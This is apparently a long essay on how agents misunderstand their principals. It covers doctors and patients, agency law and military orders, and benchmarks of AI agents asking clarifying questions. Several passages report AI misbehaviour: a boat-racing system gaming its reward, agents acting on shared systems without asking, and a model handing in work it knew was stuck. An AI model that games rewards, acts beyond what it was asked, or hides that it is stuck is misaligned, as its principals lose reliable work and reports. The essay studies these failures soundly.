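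Part of the remaining error may be impossible to remove. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review suggesting that about 30 percent of patients change their end-of-life preferences unpredictably. A system that perfectly predicted what these patients wanted last year, or a relative who remembered every conversation with them, would still be wrong about some of them today.

Some researchers propose training a language model on a patient's emails, messages and other writing to predict her preferences. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, objects that if the patient wrote about her wishes, people can read what she wrote in context, and that if she didn't, the model produces a plausible answer that at best reflects what similar people want. The first half of this objection seems too strong, since a family may not have time to search through years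 of messages. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, which defends such systems, notes how stressful these decisions are for relatives. The second half is more serious, because an average answer written in the patient's style could convince her family that she had held that view. According to *Patient preference predictors revisited*, nobody has successfully introduced a preference predictor into clinical practice.

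An AI system may also be told what a patient wants and make little use of it. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 on clinical cases. In some versions the patient stated a preference, such as valuing quality of life over length of life. The models acknowledged the stated preference in every trial, but their recommendations shifted only modestly. A modest shift may sometimes be right, if one treatment is better for almost everyone. But a patient who sees her preference acknowledged in the reply would probably assume that it had shaped the advice.

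### Financial advisers who follow their own advice

It can be hard to tell whether a surgeon who recommends surgery has misjudged the patient or has a reason to prefer operating. The economists Juhani Linnainmaa, Brian Melzer and Alessandro Previtero separated mistaken belief from conflict of interest among Canadian financial advisers by looking at how the advisers invested their own money. The advisers typically invested it as they advised their clients to. They traded often, bought funds that had recently done well, and chose expensive, actively managed funds over cheap index funds.

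Most of the advisers apparently believed what they told their clients. They put their own savings in expensive funds too, whereas an adviser who recommended such funds only for the commission would have chosen cheaper ones for himself. They may have held the expensive funds to reassure their clients, but they kept investing this way after they left the industry.

The advisers were wrong about investments, not about what their clients wanted. Both wanted good returns, but the advisers lacked the skill to get them. The study is therefore weak evidence about how often agents misread goals. It is better evidence that sincerity does not lead people to discover their mistakes, even when those mistakes cost them their own money. An adviser sees what his fund earned but has to look up what a cheaper one would have earned.

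*Patients' Preferences Matter* cites research in which doctors recommended different treatments to patients than they would choose for themselves. The doctors may still have been sincere, because a doctor may believe, rightly or wrongly, that her patients want something different from what she would want.

### Why nobody hears of these errors

Mulley and his co-authors illustrate the problem with two women who have unnecessary breast surgery. Linda is 58 and healthy, but the hospital has mixed up her biopsy results. When the pathologist finds no cancer in the tissue, the hospital opens an inquiry and Linda considers suing. Susan is 78 and has both breast cancer and heart failure. After her mastectomy she learns that a friend with breast cancer chose hormone therapy instead, expecting to die of something else before the cancer harmed her. Susan realises she would have made the same choice.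 She regrets the operation but never speaks of it again, so her surgeon never finds out.

They call Susan's case a silent misdiagnosis. A pathologist can find out that Linda had no cancer without asking her, but no laboratory test can show what Susan would have wanted. Her surgeon will learn of the mistake only if Susan discovers that another treatment would have suited her better, connects her regret with the advice she received, and goes back to say so. Most patients have little reason to do this after an irreversible operation.

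Suppose a surgeon treats 400 patients in a year and misjudges what 40 of them want. Twenty of those patients later realise they would have preferred something else, and five of them tell her. She concludes that she misjudges about one patient in 100, when the true figure is one in ten, so she sees no reason to change how she talks to patients. A hospital that counted complaints would make the same underestimate.

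This weakens the argument from human delegation. Delegation may be safe because principals correct their agents' errors, but they cannot correct errors that nobody reports. The surgeon is not resisting correction, and would probably be upset to learn what had happened. Christiano's expectation that a willing agent's errors shrink over time also depends on someone noticing them. If delegating to doctors is still tolerable in such cases, there must be another reason, such as the limited harm done by choosing the second-best treatment. Delegating to doctors may also be less tolerable than it looks.

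AI systems could learn these errors from medical records. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* lists earlier treatment choices among the data that AI surrogates could use, and warns that medical records often leave out the preferences of marginalised patients. Susan's file shows that she agreed to a mastectomy, so a system trained on files like hers would learn that women like her choose surgery. Testing it on more of these files would make it look accurate, because they would contain the same mistake.

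Mulley and his co-authors want health services to measure how often doctors misjudge preferences and to publish the results. They also advise doctors to check that they understand what matters to the patient before recommending a treatment, and then to ask whether the recommendation feels right. A patient like Susan could then object before the operation, though she would still need to know that hormone therapy was an option.

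### Are the errors small, or the preferences not yet formed?

A defender of the argument could reply that many of these errors do little harm. A surgeon may be wrong about why a patient wants a lumpectomy and still perform the operation she wants. This would explain why most women get a suitable operation even though doctors and patients rank goals so differently. A patient can also value two treatments so similarly that getting the wrong one does her little harm.

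The decision-aid trials limit this reply, because in them at least 10 to 17 patients in 100 would have made a different decision about surgery. The trials don't show how much worse off those patients would have been with the other treatment. The difference was probably slight for some, but not for a woman who has her uterus removed when she would rather have waited for menopause.

Another reply is that patients often have no settled preference for the doctor to misjudge. Most people haven't thought about chemotherapy before they need it, and they may work out what they want while the doctor explains the options. Mulley and his co-authors partly agree, since they describe a stated treatment preference as an opinion based on what the patient knows at the time. On this view, some of the gaps in the surveys are between what patients thought before treatment and what they thought afterwards.

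This makes the charge of misunderstanding less serious but gives the doctor more influence. In the 2011 survey by Lee and colleagues, 86.1 percent of women said that their providers had mentioned the advantages of a lumpectomy, but only 50.4 percent said that they had mentioned those of a mastectomy. A woman who formed her preference in such a conversation may sincerely want the lumpectomy, and her surgeon will have understood her correctly, but she might have wanted the mastectomy if she had heard as much about its advantages. The back-pain results suggest that doctors don't entirely determine what patients want, because better information moved people towards surgery when it was likely to help and away from it when they would probably recover anyway.

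## How does shared background knowledge limit misunderstandings?

A surgeon may meet a patient only a few times before operating on her, so he has little chance to learn what she cares about. In much other delegation, people know each other better or at least share background knowledge about the world. When the owner of the small firm tells her manager to cut what the firm pays its suppliers, she does not add that he must keep the workshop running, pay for what he has already ordered and stay within the law, because she knows he already knows this.

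Psychologists call shared background knowledge common ground when two people also know that they share it, so neither needs to state it. Clark and Brennan (1991) argue in *Grounding in Communication* that all collective action is built on common ground. It lets a very short instruction convey dozens of limits. The owner lost her two local suppliers because she wrongly thought her wish to keep them was common ground and left it out of her instruction.

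People add to their common ground as they talk, a process that Clark and Brennan call grounding. One person says something, and the other gives evidence of understanding, such as a nod, an "uh huh" or a reply that makes sense. They continue until both believe the listener has understood well enough "for current purposes". They therefore tolerate some misunderstanding, and more when gossiping than when one is reading out a reference number.

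Clark and Brennan also argue that people in conversation try to minimise their combined effort. A speaker often says something rough and lets the listener ask about it, because that takes less effort than composing a perfect sentence. On this view, the owner's short instruction is sensible as long as the manager notices when something is missing. But an "uh huh" shows only that the listener thinks he has understood. If the manager is sure that the owner cares only about price, he will sincerely say "fine", and she will assume he knows about the suppliers.

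### How the law reads an instruction

American agency law lets agents fill gaps in their instructions. Section 2.02 of the American Law Institute's summary of that law, the Restatement (Third) of Agency (reprinted in Open Casebook's *Agency*, 2025), gives an agent authority to do what the principal's words and conduct state or imply. The agent may also do whatever is "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands them when deciding how to act. For example, someone hired to drive a package across the country may buy petrol at the principal's expense, even if nobody mentioned petrol.

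Whether the agent's reading is reasonable depends on what he knows. If he knows what the principal means by her words, that meaning governs. Otherwise, the test is how a reasonable person in his position would read them given the context, including the circumstances he has notice of and his duty of loyalty to her.

Suppose the manager has heard the owner promise the local suppliers that she will never drop them. He then has no authority to end their contracts, however broadly she worded her instruction. If instead he joined the firm last month and nobody has mentioned these suppliers to him, a court could well find his reading of the instruction reasonable, and the new contract would bind the firm even though the owner never wanted it.

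Open Casebook also shows how context limits authority. In one example, Paul hires Adam to sign contracts to buy first-edition gaming books. One seller, who bullied Paul at school, slips in a clause that requires any claim over the bullying to go to arbitration. Adam has no authority to sign that contract, because no reasonable person would think a request to buy books covered such a clause. In a real case from 2018, a court held that a tax and estate-planning attorney had no authority to sign an arbitration agreement in his client's hospital admission form.

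The rule settles who bears the loss when shared background knowledge fails to prevent a misunderstanding. This gives principals a reason to mention unusual wishes and agents a reason to pay attention to context. The rule applies to AI agents only indirectly. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a relationship between two persons, and software is not a person in law, so an AI purchasing agent would have no legal duty to interpret the owner's wishes reasonably.

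### Incomplete contracts and the vase

To avoid the problem by writing everything down, the owner would need what economists call a complete contingent contract, an agreement that covers every possible situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why people can almost never write one. Nobody can think of every situation, and drafting terms for the ones they do think of takes time. Some terms would depend on things a court could not verify, and sometimes the parties prefer to wait until they know more. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

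Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that people who design AI systems face the same difficulty. In reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which scores what the system does, and the system learns to get a high score. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle the targets that gave points without finishing the race. They consider such gaps between the reward and what the designer wants routine and largely unavoidable, so they look at how people manage despite them.

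Their main example, which they take from earlier work on AI safety, is a robot that has learned to carry boxes across an empty room before someone puts a vase in its path. The robot is rewarded for moving boxes and not penalized for breaking things, so it knocks the vase over. A human worker with the same contract, paid by the box and told nothing about vases, would walk around it. She knows the contract has implied terms, which come from the law and her community's customs. If she broke the vase, she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed.

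Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that an AI system has to reproduce the human ability to predict how a community would judge an action in its context, and then count a predicted bad judgment against the action. They do not think designers should give the robot a fixed list of norms instead, because the same action can be judged differently in different contexts. If the boxes hold equipment that injured people urgently need, nobody will mind if the robot breaks the vase, unless the vase is sacred and the injured believe that breaking it will anger the gods. They see predicting a community's judgment as a different research problem from learning what an individual prefers, because norms belong to groups.

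The worker in the paper's example knows the norm and has a reason to obey it, while the robot lacks both. An agent who is trying to help already has the reason, so the claim about knowledge is the useful part of the argument for misunderstandings. The paper offers that claim as a conjecture and does not test it.

The vase is also an easy case because nearly everyone objects to needless breakage. A manager who predicted his community's judgments well would not steal from the suppliers or lie to them, but he could still drop them for a cheaper bidder, since most people would see that as ordinary business. To know that this owner would mind, he needs common ground that the two of them have built.

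### Private vocabularies

Psychologists have measured how quickly two people build such common ground. In *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation* (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992), one pair needed 54 words to agree on which figure one of them was describing. They needed 11 words for the same figure by the third trial and four by the sixth.

Weber and Camerer (2003), in *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure*, used a similar task to find out what happens when someone new arrives. They gave pairs of students the same 16 photographs of offices. In each round, one student, the manager, described eight of the photographs so that the other, the employee, could pick them out in order. Both earned more if they finished sooner. The average time fell from 249 seconds in the first round to 48 in the twentieth because the pairs had invented short names for the photographs. One pair first described a photograph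 at length as three people looking at charts on two computers, and ended up calling it "PowerPoint". Other pairs called the same photograph "Guy hunching" or "Woman sitting, smiling".

Weber and Camerer then merged the pairs. One manager kept her own employee and gained one from another pair, who had learned different names for the same photographs. The average time rose from 48 seconds to 130. In the last five rounds after the merger, it was still 61 seconds, compared with 52 in the last five before it. The slowdown happened in all 11 sessions. Five other groups that had three members from the start were as fast as the pairs, so group size does not explain the slowdown. The manager's original employee also slowed down because she had to wait while the manager explained.

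Before the merger, participants forecast an average of 69 seconds for the rounds that followed, but the actual average was 86. Of 43 forecasts, 33 were too optimistic. Afterwards, participants tended to blame the people from the other firm, when the cause was that the two firms used different vocabularies. An owner who replaces a long-serving manager with an AI agent could easily make both mistakes. She might underestimate how much of her shorthand only the old manager understood, and then conclude that the new agent is stupid.

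The experiment measures a milder form of the problem than the case of the office manager, who did not know that he had misunderstood. An employee who has never heard of "PowerPoint" knows that he doesn't understand, and the pair spend some time sorting it out.

### Friends, spouses and e-mails

Common ground can also make people careless. In *The closeness-communication bias*, Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues (2010) seated two students on opposite sides of a grid of objects, some of which only one of them could see. The student with the restricted view told the other what to move. On some trials she asked for "the mouse", meaning a computer mouse both could see, while a toy mouse sat in a slot hidden from her. Her partner had practised on her side of the grid and knew she could not see that slot. Partners still moved the hidden object in 15 percent of these trials when a stranger gave the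 instructions and 24 percent when a friend did.

They also tested 24 married couples, together for 14 years on average. Each speaker read out ten ambiguous phrases, such as "What have you been up to?", trying to convey one of four meanings. Speakers expected their spouses to understand them better than strangers would. The spouses did no better than the strangers, within the margin of error, and neither side's confidence was related to how often they were right.

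The phrases were deliberately ambiguous, and a long marriage may not help anyone guess which of four listed meanings a speaker intends. Savitsky and colleagues accept that a chef and a sous-chef may understand each other very well in the kitchen, but they expect trouble when people assume that understanding in one area carries over to another. A manager who has ordered parts for the owner for ten years, and can finish her sentences about parts, may be too quick to assume he knows how she feels about the suppliers.

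Writing adds another difficulty because the reader cannot hear the writer's tone. *Egocentrism over e-mail* (Kruger et al., 2005) reports five experiments showing that people tend to overestimate how well they communicate by e-mail. Writers know the tone they intend and forget that the reader may not. People mostly instruct AI agents in writing, so they are likely to make the same mistake with them.

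### Orders that outlast the plan

Armies have tried to write common ground into their orders. An American commander's order includes a statement of intent, which explains the operation's purpose so that subordinates can act sensibly when the plan fails. Shattuck and Woods (2000), in *Communication of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems*, examined how well this works in four active-duty battalions.

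Each battalion commander wrote an order with a statement of intent, and his four company commanders had a week to turn it into orders of their own. The company commanders then received two invented reports. In one, the enemy had blocked their specific task, although they could still serve the battalion's wider purpose. In the other, they had finished early and had to decide what to do next. The researchers asked the battalion commander what he expected each company commander to do, and compared his answers with theirs.

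The battalion commanders judged that 17 of the 32 decisions, or 53 percent, matched their intent. In three of the 17, the company commander had misread the information and reached the right answer by luck. In another three, the decision was substantially different, but the battalion commander accepted it because his subordinate was thinking along the right lines. Without those six, 11 of the 32 decisions matched, or 34 percent.

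Not all the failures were misunderstandings of the goal. Some company commanders made tactical errors, such as ordering a move there was no time for, and some would not act without more information. Others stuck to their original task after events had made it obsolete, or understood a technical term like "delay" differently from their superior. There were only 16 commanders, and the reports described the moments when orders are hardest to apply. Even so, they were trained professionals with a shared doctrine and a written statement of purpose, and the ones who went wrong generally did not refer to that statement. They had served under their battalion commanders for between a week and 21 months, and the length of time seemed to make no difference.

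The study also shows a limit of the common practice of having an agent restate an order. The company commanders had all presented their plans back to the battalion commander before the reports arrived. This presumably cleared up some errors in the plans, but it could not reveal how the company commanders would act in a situation that nobody had mentioned.

How much a restatement reveals depends on what the agent restates. Clark and Brennan describe a caller who reads out "F six two" and hears "F six two" back. Repetition works well for a number because it only has to be heard correctly. But a manager who repeats "cut what we pay suppliers" shows the owner only that he heard her. If he says, "I'll invite new bids for everything and take the lowest", she can stop him before he does it.

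Officers can also use invented cases when restating orders. The commander records what he would expect in three to five situations that the plan does not cover, each subordinate separately records what he would do, and they compare their answers. All four battalion commanders found the original exercise worthwhile, though that is not evidence that their subordinates made better decisions afterwards. The owner could similarly ask her manager what he would do if the lowest bid came from a firm nobody had heard of.

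### Do language models share the background?

The robot in Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's example had information only about boxes. A language model starts with far more, because it is trained on an enormous amount of human writing, including text about removal firms, insurance claims, family businesses, contract law and what people say when someone breaks their things. It probably has more information about the customs and rules of the owner's trade than a contractor who has just arrived from another industry or country. For norms that people write about often, this training seems to have given models much of what they need to predict how a community would judge an action, an ability that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wanted AI systems to reproduce.

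Stańczak, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, are less confident. They apply the theory of incomplete contracts to language models and argue that models and users often lack shared norms. For example, a model might recommend an evening in a bar to someone in a region where alcohol is forbidden. They point out that models mostly reflect Western values, because much of their training text is Western, and that a model trained mainly on writing from before the pandemic might still treat remote work as unprofessional. A model that works only with text also misses the facial expressions and gestures people use to show that something has gone wrong. This is a position paper and reports no new measurements. They note that researchers have collected large sets of social norms, but that how these collections affect models' behavior remains underexplored.

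A model can also know a norm without applying it. It may answer correctly when someone asks whether a buyer should check with the owner before dropping a supplier of thirty years. But in a long purchasing task nobody asks, so the model has to notice for itself that one of hundreds of routine steps raises this question. People have the same weakness. The students who reached for the toy mouse knew that their partner could not see it, and the company commanders who went wrong had their superior's intent in writing.

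The clinical cases described earlier suggest that language models may make little use of a preference even when the principal has stated it. An unstated preference should be even harder for them to use, since nothing in the instructions mentions it.

An investigator could measure the gap by testing each norm twice, once as a direct question and once as a situation that comes up unannounced during a long task. Suppose a model answers 98 of 100 questions correctly but follows only 80 of the norms during the tasks. At most two of the 20 failures come from ignorance. Training the model on more text about norms would do little for the other 18, while a reminder at the right moment might prevent many of them. If it had answered only 80 questions correctly, teaching it the norms would be the obvious remedy.

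General knowledge does not include the history between the owner and her two suppliers, whether she hires a person or an AI agent. A human contractor picks up some of that history over lunch or from the way she greets the delivery driver. An AI agent depends on the records it can access, and if it keeps none from earlier tasks, it starts every task in the position of the new employee after the merger. With access to the records, though, it could read thirty years of letters between the firm and its suppliers before inviting any bids, which few contractors would do.

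Common ground also requires the owner to know what her agent knows. With a person, she can guess from his age, his trade and where he grew up. She can't do this with a language model, which may know the case law on supply contracts but miss something any apprentice would see. She is therefore less sure what she can safely leave out of her instructions, and fluent replies may lead her to leave out more, as people do with friends.

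Restating the order helps with this, and the agent can do so in seconds by writing out a plan. The owner can also ask it about a dozen invented cases before it begins. She would learn from wrong answers what she needs to explain. Right answers are weaker evidence, because the agent will have to recognise such cases unprompted during the work.

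## When do agents stop or ask instead of guessing?

However much background two people share, an agent will sometimes be unsure in the middle of a job what the principal wants. He can guess, or he can stop and ask. Asking interrupts the principal and delays the work, so it makes sense only when

p × H > c

where p is the chance that his guess is wrong, H is the harm a wrong guess would do, and c is the cost of asking. Suppose the office manager sees a 5 percent chance that the owner would object to losing her two local suppliers. If losing them against her wishes would do $10,000 of harm and asking costs $100, the expected harm of guessing is $500, and he should ask.

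Suppose the true chance is still 5 percent, but he wrongly believes it is 0.5 percent. He puts the expected harm at $50 and goes ahead. He has followed the rule, but on average his choice costs the owner $400 more than asking would have.

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, apply the same rule to AI agents. In their account, a question breaks the principal's concentration and delays the work, and too many questions reduce her trust. The rule assumes that her answer will correct the agent. If it would do so only half the time, asking is worth half as much.

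An agent who follows this rule asks only when he has doubts. An organisation that wants more questions can make asking easier, but an agent who feels no doubt still won't ask. It can also tell its agents to ask whenever they see certain outward signs, even if they feel sure.

### Passing hard problems upward

In *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000), the economist Luis Garicano bases a theory of organisations on the time it takes to answer questions. In his model, workers learn to solve the common problems and pass the rest to a superior, who has learned to solve rarer ones and may pass the hardest further up. Few people then need knowledge that is hard to acquire, but each question takes up some of the superior's time.

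If each worker meets one problem a day, solves a share s of them, and takes up a fraction h of the superior's day with each of the others, she can support

n = 1 / (h(1 − s))

workers. With s = 0.8 and h = 0.1, she can support 50. If the workers could solve only 60 percent of their problems, she could support 25. The same sum applies to a fast AI agent: one that met 50 problems a day and solved 80 percent of them would fill her whole day by itself.

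The workers in Garicano's model know when they cannot solve a problem. The office manager thought he had solved his, so adding superiors would not have helped.

### Stop-work authority and Toyota's cord

In dangerous industries, employers often give every worker the right to halt a job, called stop-work authority. Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement regulations require it in US offshore oil and gas. Everyone on a facility has the authority and the responsibility to stop work that creates an imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm, and employers may not punish them for doing so. Anyone told to stop must do so at once, and work resumes only when the person with ultimate authority on the facility decides that the danger has passed.

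These rules give workers some protection when they stop, but only when danger is imminent. A worker who merely suspects he has misread what the client wants has no special protection.

Toyota's line-stop cord covers much more. An assembly worker pulls it when he notices anything abnormal, such as a part that does not fit, and a signal shows the team leader where to go. The line keeps moving until the car reaches a fixed point, and stops only if they haven't solved the problem by then. Pulling the cord is therefore mainly a request for help, and it usually causes little disruption. The worker still has to notice the problem, but each task has a standard procedure, which makes this easier because any departure from it is a reason to pull.

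### How a water utility's crews stopped work

Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021), in *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?*, watched water utility workers decide whether to stop. Havinga spent three months at the utility and went out with six of the crews that repair pipes and leaks. The researchers counted a stop whenever a crew left a job unfinished, or considered leaving it unfinished, at the assigned time and with its usual members. This definition covers much more than stopping because of danger.

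By this definition, crews stopped often. Workers on their own handed over all or part of almost half their jobs, and more than half the days Havinga observed included a stop. They usually returned the job to the dispatchers with a note of what the next crew would need. They handed jobs over because the work needed different tools or more people, would outlast the shift, or would cut off many customers' water around dinner time. Nobody asked them to justify the decision, and new workers learned when to hand over a job as part of learning the trade.

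Written procedures had much less effect. Crews filled in safety checklists before hazardous tasks, and all but one said some items were impossible to comply with. They carried on anyway, because the next crew would have faced the same conditions. Havinga saw only one stop that matched a checklist requirement. A worker found that his job lay inside a rail corridor and asked for a rail observer, but he remembered the requirement without opening the checklist.

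Crews were more reluctant to stop when customers had no water, when they had already dug a hole, or when no other crew was free. Havinga and colleagues conclude that employers should give workers another way to get the job done and make handing over a job an ordinary part of the work. Under the asking rule, the crews stopped readily because stopping caused them little trouble.

Havinga and colleagues summarise an earlier study by Weber and colleagues (2018), in which workers in focus groups said that fear of other people's reactions, worries about job security and disagreements about the risk could all keep them from stopping. Formal policies helped because workers could cite them as their reason for stopping.

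The studies' methods may explain much of the difference. People asked about stopping work for safety will tend to recall confrontations, while an observer also sees the routine handovers that people forget. In The Safety of Work's *How are stop work decisions made?*, a podcast interview, one of Weber's co-authors said that their team had never watched anyone make such a decision. Havinga accepted that there are probably many difficult stop-work decisions too. His evidence comes from a single organisation where people took workers' concerns seriously.

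Most of the stops he saw also concerned how to do the job rather than its purpose. A worker who arrives without the right pump can see that it's missing. The study shows that people readily hand back work when they know they're not in a good position to do it, but it doesn't show that they notice when they have misunderstood the goal.

### Calls that do not depend on feeling unsure

Some hospitals tell staff to call an emergency team whenever a patient shows certain signs, such as a very fast or slow pulse or low blood pressure. The reading alone is enough reason to call, so a nurse does not have to estimate the chance that her own judgment is wrong. Staff may also call if they are seriously worried for any other reason.

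Hillman and colleagues tested this system in the MERIT trial (2005), which randomly assigned 12 Australian hospitals to introduce it and 11 to continue as before. Hospitals with the system called an emergency team much more often, at 8.7 calls per 1,000 admissions compared with 3.1. But the combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care was about the same, at 5.3 per 1,000 compared with 5.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

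One likely reason is that staff often did not call the team. They called it for only 30 percent of the patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care unexpectedly. The trial is therefore weak evidence about whether calling helps, but better evidence that busy people may not follow a written rule, even one with numerical criteria.

Software can enforce such a rule more strictly. The program that carries out an AI agent's commands can block it from deleting a database or signing a contract until a person has answered, regardless of the agent's own assessment. But someone has to choose in advance which actions require a question. The owner could have saved her local suppliers by requiring the agent to ask before ending any contract more than ten years old. She would have needed to foresee that long relationships might matter, but not to think of those two suppliers in particular.

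### How often AI agents ask

Researchers have recently begun to test what AI agents do when an instruction leaves something out. They usually take a task that an agent can complete, remove part of the instruction, and let the agent ask questions of a simulated user who has the missing information.

Some agents ask much more often than others. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 sessions each on office tasks with missing information. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 percent of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

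Whether an agent asks also depends on its harness, the program that gives a model its tools and carries out its commands. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, found that the same small OpenAI model asked in 31.8 percent of runs in OpenAI's own harness but in only 10.5 percent in another, where it more often stopped without asking. They suspect that OpenAI's harness has a ready-made way to ask the user a question. If so, the effect resembles what happened at the water utility, where having an easy way to hand over a job made people more willing to delegate.

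Ji and colleagues also tested whether agents take account of potential harm, as the asking rule requires. They wrote 2,208 instructions for software maintenance jobs such as deleting old files or restarting a service. Some instructions were for work on a contained system, and others were for the same operation on a shared one, where a mistake would spread to other people and be hard to undo. The agents acted in 65.5 percent of runs in the first case and 64.0 percent in the second, so a larger H made almost no difference.

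The agents asked more often when an instruction said something like "the old one" and several objects fitted, probably because they could see the candidates and knew what to ask. Many still guessed. When the agents acted, they did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9 percent of runs if the instruction named the object exactly, but in only 8.6 percent if it was vaguest. The agents ran on fairly small models with the usual permission requests switched off, so stronger models under normal supervision may do better.

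### Whether they ask about the right thing

Missing constraints seem harder for agents to notice than a missing goal. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four harnesses on 48 tasks, removing the goal, the background information or the constraints (rules about what the agent may do). Without the constraints, agents completed the task in 77.5 percent of runs, slightly more than with full instructions. But every completed run broke at least one of the missing constraints, so none counted as a success.

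This is close to the office manager's mistake. An agent that doesn't know what to produce soon gets stuck, but it can easily finish the job without knowing about a constraint. Huang and colleagues estimated what would have happened if every agent that asked had received full instructions. Success would have risen by about 24 percentage points when the instructions left out the goal, but by only about 3 when they left out constraints, because agents rarely asked about those.

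Breaking an unstated rule isn't always poor judgment, and a careful person might have broken some of these rules too. The experiment compared AI agents only with one another, so we can't tell whether people or agents would have noticed more of the rules.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) measured the quality of agents' questions directly. Each of its 300 programming and database tasks had three to five gaps, and a simulated user answered only questions aimed at one of them. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61 percent of the gaps, and 54 percent of its questions were aimed at a gap. GPT-5.3-Codex's questions were aimed at a gap about as often (55 percent), but it asked about only 14 percent of the gaps. On the programming tasks, no model asked about more than 36 percent of the gaps.

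When OpenAI's models failed, they had mostly acted on wrong beliefs without noticing that anything was missing. Claude was more likely to notice, but in 45 percent of one class of its failures it recognised that it was stuck and handed in its work anyway. Making it easier to ask questions might help an agent that recognises it is stuck, but it would do little for one that hasn't noticed a problem.

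Developers may be able to train agents to ask better questions. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, for questions that found a gap and penalised it for irrelevant or repeated ones. The model became better at asking and completed more tasks, and training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks. They tested it on only 30 new tasks of each kind. Researchers had planted all the gaps in those tasks, so the model may not have learned to notice gaps that nobody anticipated.

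### How much the answers help

The next table compares success without asking, with asking, and with complete instructions from the start.

| Experiment and model | No questions | Agent may ask | Complete instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| Li and colleagues, GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |
| Pu and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5, one detail removed | 61% | 74% | 100% |
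| Pu and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5, two details removed | 39% | 81% | 100% |
| Trinh and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6, databases | near 0% | 39% | 91% |
| Trinh and colleagues, GPT-5.3-Codex, databases | near 0% | 5% | 86% |

The first two rows come from *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), whose 100 tasks are built from real software commissions worth at least $4,000 each. The agent questioned a simulated client, decided when to stop, and then wrote the software without further help. Pu and colleagues and Trinh and colleagues counted a task as a success if any of three attempts succeeded, so their percentages are not directly comparable with those in the first two rows.

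Asking helped in nearly every case, but it never fully made up for the missing information. Trinh and colleagues' results are low partly because an agent had to resolve every gap to succeed. An agent with a 60 percent chance of finding each of four gaps would find all four only 13 percent of the time. Li and colleagues told their agents to clarify the important details before starting, so the agents did not have to decide whether to ask. That may explain some of their better results.

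An answer can also fail to correct a misunderstanding. The nine models Li and colleagues tested still gave wrong answers on 2.8 to 6.4 percent of the requirements that the client had fully explained. The owner may tell her manager that long relationships matter and later find that he thought she meant relationships with customers.

Clarifying an unclear goal helps much more early in the work than late. Gulati and colleagues gave agents the missing information at fixed points during their work. On one set of short tasks, agents that never learned the goal succeeded 40 percent of the time. Those that learned it a tenth of the way through succeeded 78 percent of the time, but the rate fell to 50 percent when they learned it after three tenths of the work and 39 percent after seven tenths. Information about which data to use remained helpful until about halfway. These results come from small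 numbers of tasks, but they suggest that agents ask too late. When GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did ask, their first question came on average 43 and 50 percent of the way through, respectively.

Some gaps appear only once work has begun, so asking everything at the start would not solve this. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61 percent of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11 percent from the task description alone. An owner should therefore want her agent to check the goal before it starts and ask about details as they come up.

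### The cost of too many questions

If each question cost the owner $100, a manager who asked about all 1,000 of his decisions in a year would cost the owner $100,000. Many questions add no useful information. *Asking What Matters* (2026) reports on a model trained to ask only useful questions that the user could answer. The model matched GPT-5's results on software tasks while asking an average of 3.0 questions, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5.

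Too many questions also make each one less useful, because the principal stops reading them carefully. Ji and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93 percent of the agent's permission requests. Most of those requests may well have deserved approval, but someone who approves requests that often will probably check each one less closely.

Suppose the owner receives so many questions that she properly reads only one in ten. The manager's question about the suppliers is then worth only $50, a tenth of what it was, but still costs $100 to ask. The asking rule now implies that he should stay silent, although the danger to the suppliers has not changed.

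The experiments on AI agents mostly leave out the difficulty of getting a good answer from a real person. Their simulated users never tire and have the answers ready, and Li and colleagues had a second model check each reply before the agent saw it. A real owner may be in a meeting, misread the question, or not yet know what she wants. She would therefore probably gain less from an agent's questions than the experiments measured, especially if the agent asks often.

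## What leads people to admit that they do not understand?

An agent who realises he does not understand an instruction may still keep quiet. Asking takes some of the principal's time, but it can harm him more, because it shows her something he did not know. Economists who have modelled the problem find that concern for reputation can lead an agent to hide his doubts even as it makes him work harder. People often expect reputation to make him candid instead, because an agent who wants more work would look worse if the principal found the mistake later.

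### Working for a reputation

In a model he first circulated in 1982, Holmström studied career concerns, meaning an agent's interest in how present conduct affects future employers' opinion of his ability. The agent's result is

y = η + a + ε

where η is his ability, a is his effort and ε is luck. Nobody knows his ability at first, including him. Employers see only y, and they pay him next year according to how able they then think he is. They subtract the effort they expect from someone in his position. If the result is still better than they expected, they attribute a share

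w = σ_η² / (σ_η² + σ_ε²)

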